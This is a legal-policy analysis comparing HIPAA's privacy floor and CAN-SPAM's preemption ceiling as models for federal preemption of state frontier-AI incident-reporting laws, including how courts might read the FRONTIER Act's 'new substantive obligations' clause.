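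HIPAA also preserves state reporting laws, whether or not they are stricter than the federal rule. Section 1178 protects state laws on reporting disease, injury, child abuse, births and deaths, along with public health surveillance and investigation. It also lets states require health plans to report information for audits and licensing. Without these clauses, such laws could have failed to qualify as stricter, because a doctor who reports a case of tuberculosis discloses more about the patient. HHS's *Does HIPAA Privacy Rule preempt state laws* says that a provider need not follow a contrary provision of the Privacy Rule where these exceptions apply.

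These clauses are a closer precedent for AI incident reports than the privacy floor is, because they cover dangerous events that a government office needs to know about. They show that Congress can protect a state duty by naming its subject, without making a court judge how strict it is. But the case for local reports is stronger in public health, because a county health department can trace and treat people exposed to tuberculosis, while a state agency may have little power to contain a stolen AI model.

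### What states did with their freedom

The floor preserved existing state laws. California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, which dates from 1981, lets patients sue over the negligent release of their records and recover $1,000 without proving harm. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue. California has since extended its act to some health apps that HIPAA does not cover.

States also added new laws. Texas's 2011 medical privacy statute, which took effect in September 2012, applies to almost anyone who possesses identifiable health information, whereas HIPAA is mostly limited to providers, insurers, billing intermediaries and their contractors. The Texas law gives providers 15 business days to supply an electronic health record after a patient's written request, compared with HIPAA's usual 30 calendar days. A broad federal ceiling on medical privacy rules could have ended the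 right to sue under California law and prevented Texas from passing its statute.

Other federal privacy laws also generally leave state law in place, and states have increasingly built on them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Some states have extended protection to new industries and kinds of data, and some have passed comprehensive privacy laws. This supports the prediction that states will use the freedom a floor gives them, as well as the industry's prediction that they will not all use it in the same way.

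In medical privacy, unlike in frontier AI, the strictest state's law does not become the national standard in practice. A clinic in Dallas, for example, follows Texas law and can usually ignore California's.

### How differences between states affected medical records

The most thorough study of these differences began in 2005, when a federal health research agency hired the research institute RTI International to find out what was holding up the electronic exchange of medical records. RTI worked with teams from 33 states and Puerto Rico, which became known as the Health Information Security and Privacy Collaboration. Comparing the rules and practices was expensive. Baker Donelson's *Health Care Policy 2007* (2007) describes an $11.5 million, 18-month contract, while the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation put its value at $17 million.

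Each team asked local hospitals, insurers, public health officials and others how they would handle 18 scenarios. The summary report by Dimitropoulos (2007), *Privacy and Security Solutions for Interoperable Health Information Exchange*, describes wide differences in their answers. In a scenario about a bus passenger with tuberculosis, health departments in some states would have told the bus company about the incident without naming the patient, while others would have named the patient but withheld the diagnosis.

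State consent rules caused more trouble. HIPAA lets doctors share most records for treatment without asking the patient, but many states require written consent, especially for mental health, HIV or addiction records. Some electronic systems could not separate out the sensitive parts of a record, so staff printed it, blacked out what they could not share, and faxed the rest.

State law was only one cause. Most participating organizations asked patients for consent before sharing records for treatment, even where no state law required it. Some asked for ethical reasons or to reduce the risk of lawsuits, and many wrongly believed that HIPAA required it. The teams found the greatest variation in how organizations interpreted HIPAA's own rules, some of which HHS had deliberately left flexible. A separate federal regulation on addiction treatment records added to the confusion. A ceiling would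 have removed the differences between state laws but left these other causes in place.

The floor did create a problem, because providers had to know that state law still applied. At least two teams found providers who treated HIPAA as a ceiling and were unaware of stricter state rules. Ten teams described their own states' laws as generally confusing, and eleven reported that organizations shared less information than the law allowed because they did not understand it. The relevant provisions were often scattered across many chapters of state law. A frontier developer with its own legal department is less likely to make such mistakes than a small medical practice.

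Many teams wanted national standards for transferring records between states, and some wanted a model consent form. They thought states would take too long to agree among themselves. Only six teams recommended clarifying or revising the Privacy Rule. Some teams from states with strict privacy laws considered relaxing them, so the demand for uniformity extended beyond file formats to the laws themselves. Others began removing conflicts themselves. RTI International's *State-Level Activity Currently Being Planned or Conducted* reports that Arkansas was reviewing its laws to make them consistent with HIPAA.

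These findings show what kinds of problems arose but are a poor guide to their size, because the teams relied on participants' accounts and did not count how many records arrived late or never arrived. Two years later, Banger, Rizk and colleagues (2009) wrote in *Health Information Privacy and Security Collaboration (HISPC)* that technology could accommodate a range of approaches to privacy, but that too much variation would make exchange inefficient. Their summary gives no figure for how much variation would be too much.

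### What the floor was expected to cost

HHS's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* acknowledged that the department's first cost estimate for the Privacy Rule had left out several significant areas for lack of information. In December 2000, First Consulting Group tried to fill three of these gaps in a study for the hospital industry, estimating what hospitals would spend on limiting disclosures to the minimum necessary, on contracts with business partners, and on following stricter state laws. The American Hospital Association (2019) later posted the study online. Relias Media's *The cost of privacy just went way up* reported the separate figure for state laws.

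| Estimate | Who would pay | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HHS, proposed rule | Whole health care sector | $3.8 billion over five years |
| First Consulting Group, three provisions that HHS left out | Hospitals | $4 billion to $22.5 billion over five years |
| First Consulting Group, stricter state laws alone | Hospitals | $372 million over five years |
| HHS, final rule | Whole health care sector | $17.6 billion over ten years |

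Following stricter state laws accounted for about 9% of the lower total for the three provisions, or about $15,000 a year for each of the roughly 5,000 community hospitals at the time. The federally required contracts with business partners would have cost hospitals $2.3 billion, six times as much as following stricter state laws. In HHS's final estimate, the federal duty to disclose no more than necessary cost about $5.8 billion over ten years, a third of the total (Federal Register, 2000). Most of the expected cost therefore came from the federal privacy rule itself, and a ceiling would not have avoided it.

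All these figures are forecasts, and nobody seems to have measured afterwards what the stricter state laws cost. The hospital industry had a reason to estimate high, but its figure also leaves out doctors and insurers. *Health Information* (2004), a study by Congress's audit agency, GAO, covers the first year under the rule. Groups representing providers and health plans said that the year had gone more smoothly than expected and that the new procedures had become routine, though they still had complaints about particular provisions.

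HIPAA's total costs are a poor guide to the total for frontier AI. HIPAA applies to hundreds of thousands of organizations, many of them small practices without a lawyer, so even a minor duty is expensive across the sector. The earlier estimate for AI was about $22 million a year across ten large developers, compared with $74 million a year for hospitals alone under HIPAA. But each AI developer would pay about $2.2 million a year, far more than the roughly $15,000 for each hospital, because a hospital mostly has to follow only one state's law.

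## What did a federal ceiling do to state spam laws under CAN-SPAM?

Congress set a federal ceiling on commercial email rules in 2003 with the CAN-SPAM Act, short for Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing. The act displaced most state laws written specifically for such email. States kept the power to prohibit "falsity or deception" in these messages, but courts still disagree about how much that phrase covers.

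### The California law that never took effect

By late 2003 more than thirty states had laws on spam. Some required advertisers to put a label such as "ADV" in the subject line, and others prohibited forged sender addresses. California went further in September, when Governor Gray Davis signed a law banning unsolicited commercial email to Californians unless they had agreed to receive it or already did business with the sender. Recipients could have sued for $1,000 a message. The ban was to start on January 1, 2004.

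CAN-SPAM became law on December 16, 2003. Nearly all of it took effect on January 1, 2004, the day California's consent rule was due to start, so that rule never applied. The federal act instead lets a company email anyone until the recipient asks it to stop. Senders must offer a working way to opt out, honor requests within 10 business days, include a postal address and make clear that the message is an advertisement. They may not use materially false sender information or deceptive subject lines. Federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers can sue under the act, but ordinary recipients cannot.

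Congress gave its reason in the act's findings. State laws imposed different requirements, and an email address does not show which state its owner lives in, so a law-abiding business could hardly know which laws to follow. Congress thought this was partly why state laws had failed to control spam, and it declared a substantial government interest in regulating commercial email "on a nationwide basis".

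The preemption clause displaces any state law that "expressly regulates" commercial email, apart from whatever in that law prohibits falsity or deception. A second paragraph spares state laws that are not specific to email, such as trespass, contract and tort law, and laws on fraud or computer crime. The table shows how the clause applies to some typical state rules.

| State rule | Effect of CAN-SPAM |
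|---|---|
| Marketers need consent before they send an advertisement | Displaced |
| Every advertisement must carry a label in the subject line | Displaced |
| Nobody may forge a sender's address to mislead recipients | Survives |
| Nobody may put a false statement in a subject line | Displaced for trivial errors; courts disagree about what else a state must require |
| Contract or fraud law that covers every business | Survives |

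CAN-SPAM can preempt one part of a state statute and leave another in force, because its exception saves a law only "to the extent" that it prohibits falsity or deception. California lost its consent rule but kept section 17529.5 of its business code, which prohibits misleading subject lines and falsified sender information.

### What counts as "falsity or deception"?

One of the first appeals over the exception involved eleven travel advertisements. Mark Mumma ran a small web company in Oklahoma and websites opposing spam. Over six weeks, Cruise.com sent his company offers that wrongly said the company had signed up for them. Each message's header also included an internet address with no apparent link to the sender. The messages did give Cruise.com's name, phone number and an opt-out link, but Mumma told Cruise.com's lawyer that "only idiots" used such links. He threatened to sue for at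 least $150,000 unless Cruise.com paid him $6,250.

Oklahoma's law prohibited misrepresenting "any information" about where a message came from, so a small mistake could violate it. In *Omega World Travel v. Mummagraphics Inc* (2006), the Fourth Circuit held that CAN-SPAM displaced a claim under that law. CAN-SPAM lets states prohibit "falsity or deception", and the court acknowledged that "falsity" can mean either any untrue statement or deceit. It chose deceit because Congress had paired the word with "deception", and because the federal act itself punishes only *materially* false sender information. If states could punish every error, the exception would leave the federal ceiling with little effect.

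The court also worried that Oklahoma's rule would become "a de facto national standard". A bulk email reaches many states at once, and its sender often cannot tell which, so a careful company would have to obey the strictest state's law everywhere. In *Fourth Circuit Rejects Anti-Spam Lawsuit*, the law professor Goldman (2006) called the decision a huge win for email marketers and concluded that, at a minimum, states could no longer penalize immaterial falsehoods.

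The Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California and Washington, took the same approach in *Gordon v. Virtumundo* (2009). James Gordon sued a marketing company under Washington's Commercial Electronic Mail Act because the sender line of its messages gave a topic, such as "CriminalJustice", instead of the company's name. Gordon admitted that nobody had misled him, and a public registry showed who owned the internet domains. The court held that he was complaining about incomplete information, and that a state rule requiring the company's name in the sender line would be a labeling rule, which Congress had displaced. States could still apply traditional tort theories, such as fraud, to email.

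The Ninth Circuit (2018) later rejected a similar claim over invented sender names because the domain names were accurate and the subject lines showed the messages were commercial.

These decisions did not settle how closely a state claim had to resemble fraud. A fraud victim normally has to show that they believed a lie and suffered a loss because of it. Somebody who deletes an email with the deliberately false subject line "You have won a car" can show neither. *CA Appeals Court* (2011), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, says that federal trial judges in California reached conflicting results, and that some held the state's statute preempted because it required no proof of reliance or damages. An earlier post, *Expansive Preemption of State Anti-Spam Laws Is Curtailed*, found that a slight majority of the cases so far had gone against state spam laws.

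A California appeals court took the other side in *Hypertouch v. ValueClick* (2011). Hypertouch, which provided email service to about 100 customers, sued over advertisements that allegedly used deceptive subject lines and sender information. The trial judge had dismissed the case, reasoning that CAN-SPAM spared only state laws that required proof of every element of fraud. Under the appeals court's ruling, a state could leave out some elements, such as the advertiser's knowledge that a statement was false, according to Michel Lawyers' *State Law Allowing for Suits Against Deceptive E-Mail Advertising*. But federal judges did not have to follow a state court's interpretation of a federal clause, so the outcome of a California case could depend on whether a state or federal court heard it.

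### The lawsuits over "today only" sales

Washington's 1998 email law prohibits false or misleading information in the subject line of a commercial email sent to a state resident. Many companies assumed that this covered only subject lines that disguised an advertisement as something else. In *Brown v. Old Navy*, customers accused the clothing chain of announcing that sales were about to end and then extending them. A federal court asked the Washington Supreme Court what the prohibition covered. On April 17, 2025, the Washington court ruled 5–4 that it covers any false or misleading information in a subject line, even when the email is obviously an advertisement.

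The law then allowed $500 per violation, and plaintiffs did not have to show that they had read the message. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *CEMA-ingly Endless Litigation*, counted 105 lawsuits in the year after the ruling and calculated that a single email to 5,000 Washington residents could cost the sender $2.5 million. They defend retailers in more than a dozen of these cases, but other counts are not far below theirs. Levine, in *Nike, Macy’s, and Old Navy Email Lawsuits*, counted roughly 80 to 100 in October 2026, compared with eight before *Brown*. The figure of eight is probably too low, given how often Gordon alone went to court.

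Most of the retailers argued that CAN-SPAM displaced the claims. *Emerging Digital Marketing Risks* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morgan Lewis, sets out their position that *Omega* and *Gordon* preserve only state claims that closely resemble fraud. On that view, a person who never opened the email has no claim.

Trial judges have not accepted this. In the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Harrison Ma v. Nike, Inc* (2026), the plaintiff complained about subject lines such as "2 days only: Save up to 50%", sent on June 10, 2022 for an offer that Nike then extended to June 18. Judge James Robart let the case continue for three main reasons:

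- Congress used the word "fraud" in the next paragraph of the preemption clause, so it presumably meant something broader by "falsity or deception".
- A Senate committee had explained in 2003 that state laws against deception did not threaten the national standard, because a legitimate business would not be deceiving people anyway.
- *Gordon* was about sender names, and the plaintiff in that case had not identified any misleading subject line.

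Judges reached the same result in cases against Vineyard Vines, Fullbeauty and Ulta, according to Inside Class Actions' *District Courts Appear Skeptical of CAN-SPAM Preemption and Constitutional Challenges to CEMA* (2026). Data Privacy and Security Insider's *No Easy Walkaway* (2026) reported another such ruling, against Skechers, on May 19. Sheridan and colleagues conceded in April that Washington's federal trial courts had been unanimous, and the concession is persuasive because they are lawyers on the losing side.

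The retailers also lost on the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine the pork producers invoked against California in *Ross*. Inside Class Actions reports that judges did not regard adjusting subject lines, or filtering mailing lists by state, as a substantial burden on interstate trade. A retailer that can filter its list by state no longer has the problem Congress described in 2003. The federal ceiling remains in force, although it was written for email addresses that did not show where their owners lived, and many online shops now have a delivery address for each customer.

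Washington's legislature responded to the lawsuits faster than the courts could. On March 23, 2026, eleven months after *Brown*, Governor Bob Ferguson signed a bill that cut the amount per violation to $100 and required clearer proof of what the sender knew. By mid-April, lawyers had filed more than a dozen similar suits in Maryland, others in Indiana and the first in Florida, according to Sheridan and colleagues.

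A higher court may still side with the retailers. Law360's *Home Depot, Keurig Spam Suits Paused For 9th Circ. Ruling* reported in September 2026 that a federal judge had paused suits against Home Depot and other companies until the Ninth Circuit decided a related appeal involving the operators of Aeropostale. It is unclear whether that appeal will resolve the preemption question. Other cases are moving ahead, and in October a judge again refused to dismiss a suit against Hanes (Law360's *Hanes Loses Latest Bid To Escape Suit Over Marketing Emails*). Almost 23 years after CAN-SPAM took effect, national retailers still cannot be sure whether state law governs a claim like "sale ends tonight" in their marketing emails.

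### Did CAN-SPAM reduce spam?

In December 2005, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main enforcer of CAN-SPAM, reported to Congress on the act's first two years. It concluded that legitimate marketers had adopted the practices the act required and that enforcers had gained a useful tool. Federal agencies, states and internet providers had together brought more than 50 cases. The FTC also cited figures from MX Logic, a filtering company, which classed 67% of the email it handled in the first eight months of 2005 as spam, down from about three-quarters a year earlier.

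The FTC attributed much of the improvement in people's inboxes to technology. In a test that year, its staff posted new email addresses online and counted what arrived over five weeks. Filters at two email services blocked about 86% and 95% of the spam. An improvement in filtering of that size would hide any modest effect of the law on what users saw.

Users noticed little change. When the Pew Internet & American Life Project surveyed about 1,400 internet users in early 2005, 28% of those with a personal email account said they were getting more spam than a year before, and 22% said less.

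Compliance depended heavily on who was sending the email. In 2005, FTC staff signed up with 100 large online retailers and later asked them to stop sending messages. About nine in ten honored every request. But MX Logic, which checked random samples of unsolicited commercial email every week during 2004, found that only about 3% met the act's requirements. The senders who ignored the federal rules would probably have ignored California's consent rule as well.

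The criminologist Alex Kigerl published a more formal test in 2009, using about two million spam messages sent between 1998 and 2008. Kigerl grouped them by month and used an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend before an event and checks whether it shifts afterwards. The act had no observable effect on the volume of spam or on how much of it came from the United States. Kigerl also tracked compliance with three legal requirements, which fell for one and did not change for the other two. The sample contained only spam, so the study could not show whether ordinary retailers behaved better.

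None of this evidence can isolate the effect of preemption. On January 1, 2004, the country gained new federal duties and new federal enforcement and lost most state spam laws, so a before-and-after comparison measures all three changes together. The ceiling applied in every state, so there were no states without one to compare against. California's consent rule never operated, so it left no record for comparison. Researchers could have looked for a larger change in states that lost stricter laws, but they would have needed to know where each recipient lived, which email addresses do not show. Spammers were also moving to networks of hijacked computers and to servers abroad, where neither federal nor state law had much effect.

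Congress said state spam laws had failed partly because they varied, but replacing them with a single federal standard did not visibly reduce spam. This result rules out the strong claim that a federal ceiling would succeed where the state laws had failed.

### Which statute does frontier AI reporting resemble?

Comparing HIPAA with CAN-SPAM can show which conditions made each law's approach to preemption reasonable, and whether frontier AI reporting shares those conditions. The comparison cannot show which kind of preemption clause works better in general, because the two laws also differ in other ways.

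| | HIPAA's privacy floor | CAN-SPAM's ceiling | Closer to frontier AI reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated parties | Hundreds of thousands of health care organizations | Anyone who sends commercial email | HIPAA, but with perhaps ten large developers |
| Can they tell which state's law applies? | Usually | Often not in 2003 | HIPAA |
| Federal duty | Detailed privacy rules | Weaker than the California rule it displaced | HIPAA, under the FRONTIER Act's July text |
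| Room for stricter state rules | Wide | Narrow | CAN-SPAM under the July text; HIPAA under the November summary |
| Litigation over preemption | Scattered cases | Repeated waves of cases | HIPAA in volume; CAN-SPAM in the kind of dispute |

**Number of regulated parties.** Neither statute is a close match, because both cover far more organizations than any frontier AI law. HIPAA is closer, since it mainly covers known institutions that already deal with regulators. CAN-SPAM covers everyone from a bakery with a mailing list to spammers who hide their identities. Small businesses like the bakery gain the most from a single national rule because they cannot afford to research the laws of fifty states, whereas a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue can. But the developer, like an email marketer and unlike most hospitals, faces the difficulty of operating in every state at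 once.

Frontier developers also seem more like the large retailers whose compliance the FTC tested than like spammers, because a government can find them and they have reputations and assets to lose. Evidence that spammers ignored CAN-SPAM is therefore a poor reason to expect a federal AI reporting law to fail.

Congress's stated reason for the spam ceiling, the difficulty of knowing which state's law applies, does not carry over to AI. A hospital knows where it treats its patients, although some providers in the RTI study had overlooked stricter state laws. A frontier developer can tell even more easily which laws apply, because its duties in California, New York and Illinois depend mainly on its revenue and the computing power used to train its models. It can file a report without finding out where a particular user lives.

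The Fourth Circuit's other concern, that state law could set a de facto national standard, applies better to frontier AI. Davis Wright Tremaine used almost the court's own words when it wrote in 2026 that three states had created "a de facto national compliance standard" for frontier AI. But a developer can satisfy New York's deadline by sending New York a report, whereas an email marketer that did not know its recipients' locations had to change every message to satisfy Oklahoma.

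With CAN-SPAM, Congress replaced a California rule requiring consent with a weaker federal right to opt out, so Californians lost protection that their legislature had just given them. Patients lost no such protection under HIPAA, because it left more protective state rules in force. Like CAN-SPAM, the June draft on AI would have weakened a state requirement, replacing New York's 72-hour deadline with a 15-day one.

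Most of the duties in the July version of the FRONTIER Act match or exceed those of the states, so it is a much better exchange than the one Californians got in 2003, except where its thresholds would release companies that now owe duties to a state. But some of the duties that justify its ceiling would depend on regulations not yet written, a risk that CAN-SPAM did not carry. In 2003 Congress wrote the main federal duties into the act itself, and they took effect at the same time as the ceiling.

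Section 9 of the July bill follows CAN-SPAM's pattern, displacing state rules on listed subjects and sparing laws that apply to businesses generally. Washington State's spam law has exposed retailers to large claims despite CAN-SPAM's ceiling, which suggests that the state laws a federal ceiling spares can still matter.

But section 9 has no exception for falsity or deception. California's SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A clause like CAN-SPAM's would clearly preserve that prohibition. Under section 9, a developer could argue that the prohibition concerns risk transparency and is therefore displaced, and California might have to rely on its general consumer protection laws instead. Trahan's November summary would keep stronger state standards in force, which is closer to HIPAA's approach.

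**Litigation.** A ceiling did not give companies certainty any sooner than a floor did. Courts decided *Omega* almost three years after CAN-SPAM took effect and *Hypertouch* seven years after, and the argument over subject lines began again in 2025. Under HIPAA, which set a floor, the Florida nursing homes waited until 2013 for a ruling. In both statutes, Congress left judges to compare state and federal law using ambiguous terms.

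Frontier AI laws should produce far fewer lawsuits than email laws have. Washington State let individuals claim $500 for each message, and retailers send millions of messages, which made it worthwhile for law firms to look for cases. Under the three state AI laws, only public officials can seek civil penalties, and most developers will report few incidents. HIPAA similarly gives patients no right to enforce it in court.

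Even a few lawsuits could leave a great deal uncertain. If one developer refused to file in New York and claimed that federal law had displaced the duty, the court's ruling would affect every other large developer. The phrase "new substantive obligations" in section 9 is at least as open to argument as "falsity or deception". If courts took as long to interpret it as the Fourth Circuit took with CAN-SPAM, developers could release several generations of models before they knew which reports they had to file.

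## How would courts read a ceiling, and how would they tell that a state duty is stricter?

Judges start with the wording of a preemption clause, and the two ceilings that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed in 2026 are worded very differently. The June draft covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The July FRONTIER Act covers "new substantive obligations" in listed subject areas. Under a floor, a court would instead have to decide whether the state duty or the federal one is stricter, which can be hard.

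Courts would not necessarily presume that Congress meant to leave state law alone. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption for statutes with an express preemption clause in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), but some lower courts still apply it to health and safety laws.

### A law's words and its effects

Bullock notes that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have to compare it with clauses they have already interpreted. "Relating to" is very broad. It covers any state law that refers to the federal subject or has a connection with it. CAN-SPAM's "expressly regulates" is much narrower. Bullock reads it as a facial test, in which a court asks whether the state law, on its face, names and regulates the subject Congress reserved. He places "specifically regulating" between the two and thinks it arguably calls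 for a functional test, in which a court asks what the state law does in practice.

Suppose a state prohibits the sale of any AI model whose developer did not check before release whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The law's text regulates sales, but a developer can comply only by testing the model before release, which the June draft counts as development. The law would survive if a court looked only at what the text regulates, but it would probably be preempted if the court looked at what the law makes developers do.

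The Supreme Court dealt with a similar sales ban in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California required slaughterhouses to immediately put down animals that could not walk, and banned them from butchering the animals or selling the meat. Federal rules let a slaughterhouse hold a pig that could not walk and process it if an inspector found no disease. The Federal Meat Inspection Act bars states from imposing requirements on slaughterhouse operations that add to or differ from its own. The state law's defenders argued that this clause did not cover the ban on selling the meat because the ban regulated sales.

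The justices unanimously disagreed. In a passage that Bullock quotes, the Court said that the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". It reasoned that otherwise a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from those that did not follow it.

Lower courts have used similar reasoning under other statutes. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act displaces most state and local rules concerning the energy use of household appliances. When Berkeley, California, prohibited gas pipes in new buildings, the Ninth Circuit held in *California Restaurant Association v. City of Berkeley* (2023) that the Act displaced the ban. Although the city had regulated pipes rather than appliances, the ban prevented people from using gas stoves in those buildings.

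These cases support Bullock's prediction but do not prove it. Bullock says that the clauses in these other statutes are broader than the June draft's. A state could also argue that "specifically" limits preemption to laws that single out AI development in their text. *National Meat* also left room for some state laws. The Court distinguished California's rules from a complete ban on butchering horses for food, which keeps horses out of the slaughterhouse and does not tell workers how to handle the animals that arrive. By analogy, a state that banned AI companions for children would probably be in a stronger position than one that prescribed how developers must train the companions.

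### Which laws would the June draft have reached?

A functional test would have extended the June draft's preemption well beyond catastrophic risk, because the draft had a broad definition of development. It covered a developer's work on a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it met the thresholds for release. The table lists state measures, besides the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, that Bullock thinks the draft would or might have preempted.

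| State measure | Subject | Bullock's view |
|---|---|---|
| Texas's TRAIGA | Bans developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes, among other things | Almost certainly preempted |
| California's AB 2013 | Summaries of training data | Almost certainly preempted |
| Colorado's SB 189 | Replaced an algorithmic bias law with lighter duties | Almost certainly preempted |
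| Some rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act | Automated decision-making | Almost certainly preempted |
| Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act and similar laws | Child safety in chatbots | Might be preempted |

According to Bullock, a few commentators read the draft more narrowly, arguing that it would preempt only the three frontier safety laws and future laws like them. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded more cautiously that the language "could preempt several state laws imposing obligations on developers", including those three. But even Trahan, one of the draft's sponsors, did not adopt the narrowest reading, since the list from her office that Roll Call reported went beyond those three laws.

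Chatbot laws are the hardest to classify. The draft would have left alone state laws "applicable to activities occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model, as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. The Future of Privacy Forum thought this exception would probably protect a law about how companies offer chatbots to the public. It was less sure the exception would protect a law that required developers to change how they train, test or design a model before release.

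Whether a particular state law is preempted could depend on engineering. Suppose a state bans companies from offering minors a chatbot that encourages self-harm. If a company can comply by filtering the chatbot's answers, the law regulates a product already on the market. If filters miss so many harmful answers that the company has to retrain the model, the law in practice controls how companies train their models, and Bullock thinks a court would probably find it preempted. The same law could become valid as filters improved.

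The July bill avoids much of this argument because it lists the subjects it covers and exempts laws that protect minors. Bullock had opposed the June draft. In a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, he called the July version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still saw flaws to fix.

A functional test could still matter under section 9 of the July bill. Suppose a state let hospitals use AI only from developers that publish a state-approved plan for managing catastrophic risk. The duty would formally apply to hospitals, but a developer could cite *National Meat* to argue that the state was regulating developers through their customers. Section 9's exception for rules on deployers might not save the law, because it does not cover substantive obligations on developers. The bill does let states set rules for their own purchases and use of AI, so a state could probably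 impose the same condition on its public hospitals.

### Does "new" spare the laws that already exist?

Under section 9 of the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, no state may "adopt or enforce" a requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the covered areas. California's SB 53 has imposed duties on developers since January 1, 2026. The bill does not define "new", and a court could read the word in at least three ways.

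California would argue that "new" obligations are those added after Section 9 takes effect. The state could then keep SB 53 as it stood on that date but could not make it stricter. A developer would reply that "new" obligations are any that a state AI law creates, as opposed to duties under general law, such as the duty not to commit fraud. On that reading, California could no longer enforce SB 53's main duties.

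A court could also take "new" to mean additional to the federal duties. States could then keep or pass laws that repeat the federal duties, but not laws that go beyond them. The table shows how each reading would affect three state duties, assuming the July bill's federal duties are in force.

| State duty | "New" means later than the federal law | "New" means additional to federal duties | "New" means created by state AI law |
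|---|---|---|---|
| Framework under SB 53, from a developer that also owes a federal framework | Survives | Probably survives | Displaced |
| Framework under SB 53, from a company that spends too little on AI to owe a federal one | Survives | Displaced | Displaced |
| Audits by state-licensed auditors, if New York adds them after the federal law | Displaced | Displaced | Displaced |

California has a good argument from the text. Courts try to give every word of a statute some effect, and "new" would add little if section 9 already covered every obligation in a state AI law. The June draft said that no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a covered law, and "continue in effect" plainly applied to laws already in force. The July bill omits those words, so a court might infer that the sponsors meant to spare existing laws. That inference would be weak, because the June text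 was a discussion draft that nobody introduced in Congress.

Developers can argue from the word "enforce" that section 9 covers existing state laws. If it applied only to future laws, a ban on adopting them would have been nearly enough, so a separate ban on enforcing laws suggests that Congress meant to cover existing ones too. But preemption clauses often contain overlapping verbs, and the ban on enforcement would still be useful if a state adopted a prohibited law anyway.

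The sponsors' stated purpose also helps developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes section 9 as "aimed at" the three state frontier laws. If all three survived, the federal law would add a fourth set of duties instead of creating the single standard the sponsors promised.

A court might give the summary little weight, though, because members of Congress vote on a bill's text, and a document from a sponsor's office carries less authority than a committee report. A Senate committee report helped persuade Judge Robart in the Nike email case. The summary also repeats the phrase "new substantive obligations" without explaining "new".

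Most published comments have assumed that section 9 would displace the existing laws. *Congress moves at tech pace* took the summary's list to mean that the bill would override all three. Americans for Responsible Innovation seems to have assumed the same, since it complained that preemption would be "effective immediately" while the federal system of private verifiers would take years to set up. That delay would be less worrying if existing state duties continued. But one source is an online commentary and the other is an advocacy group's press statement, so neither is a strong guide to how a judge would read "new".

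California has the better argument from the bill's wording, although the bill's purpose favors developers. The Supreme Court has generally put the text first in recent years, so sponsors who wanted to displace SB 53 would take a serious risk by keeping "new". They could remove that risk by deleting the word or by naming the three state laws in the bill.

Even if "new" refers to timing, some questions would remain open. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, but developers do not have to hire auditors until January 1, 2028. If section 9 became law in mid-2027, a court would have to decide whether to date the duty from its enactment or from when it takes effect. New York's AI office could also write more reporting rules under the RAISE Act. Section 9 bars new obligations in regulations as well as statutes, so it would probably block any rule adopted after the federal law took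 effect.

### How far do the other words reach?

The word "substantive" could also cause disputes. Lawyers often contrast it with "procedural", and a state might argue that a filing fee, a report's format or even a shorter deadline is procedural. A court could accept that argument for a fee or a format. It could hardly treat the duty to report incidents as procedural, because section 9 names incident reporting as a covered area and that reading would give that part of the clause no effect.

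Americans for Responsible Innovation raised a different concern, that drafting problems could extend preemption to laws on AI safety for patients and consumers. This risk is fairly low for most of section 9, because its paragraphs on transparency and auditing mention catastrophic risk, which the bill defines in terms of frontier models and very large harms.

The paragraph on incident reporting is broader, because it covers incidents involving any AI model and lists catastrophic harm as only one of several examples. If a state required the developer of a small diagnostic model to report errors that injured patients, the developer could plausibly argue that section 9 displaced the requirement. The state could point to the paragraph's heading, which refers to frontier AI, but courts do not let a heading override text they consider clear.

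The bill could resolve these doubts by requiring courts to read ambiguous language in favor of state authority, as both Anthropic and Americans for Responsible Innovation have recommended, but Section 9 contains no such requirement.

### When is a state duty stricter?

The floor in Trahan's November summary would avoid the dispute over "new", but courts would need a way to compare state and federal standards. That is difficult when each is stricter in a different respect. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum described a mismatch in which the June draft allowed more time to report than New York and Illinois but did not require actual harm before a report was due.

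Suppose Congress made the draft's reporting rule a floor. Developers would have 15 days to report an incident, whether or not it hurt anyone. State A requires reports within 72 hours, but only for incidents that cause injury. On day 0, a developer discovers two incidents. In one, thieves stole a model's weights and used them in an attack that injured someone. In the other, the developer lost control of a model but regained it before anyone was hurt.

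| Incident | Comparing each provision | Comparing whole laws, if the court finds federal law stricter | Comparing whole laws, if the court finds state law stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft that led to an injury | State report by day 3; federal report by day 15 | Federal report by day 15 | State report by day 3; federal report by day 15 |
| Loss of control with no injury | Federal report by day 15 | Federal report by day 15 | Federal report by day 15 |

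The developer owes both federal reports in every column, because a floor never excuses anyone from the federal duty. The method of comparison affects only State A's report on the theft.

A court that compared individual provisions would look at the deadline and the type of incident separately. State A's 72-hour deadline is stricter, so it would remain in force. Its injury condition is laxer, so a developer would still have to report a near miss to the federal government. As the table shows, the developer would have to report the theft quickly and the loss of control more slowly.

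A court using this method might still go wrong by combining State A's deadline with the federal definition and requiring reports on near misses within 72 hours, although neither legislature passed such a rule. It might also make the opposite mistake and throw out State A's deadline along with the injury condition. It would be safer to treat each deadline and the incidents it covers as one duty. State A's duty to report injuries within 72 hours would then be stricter than the federal duty to report the same injuries within 15 days.

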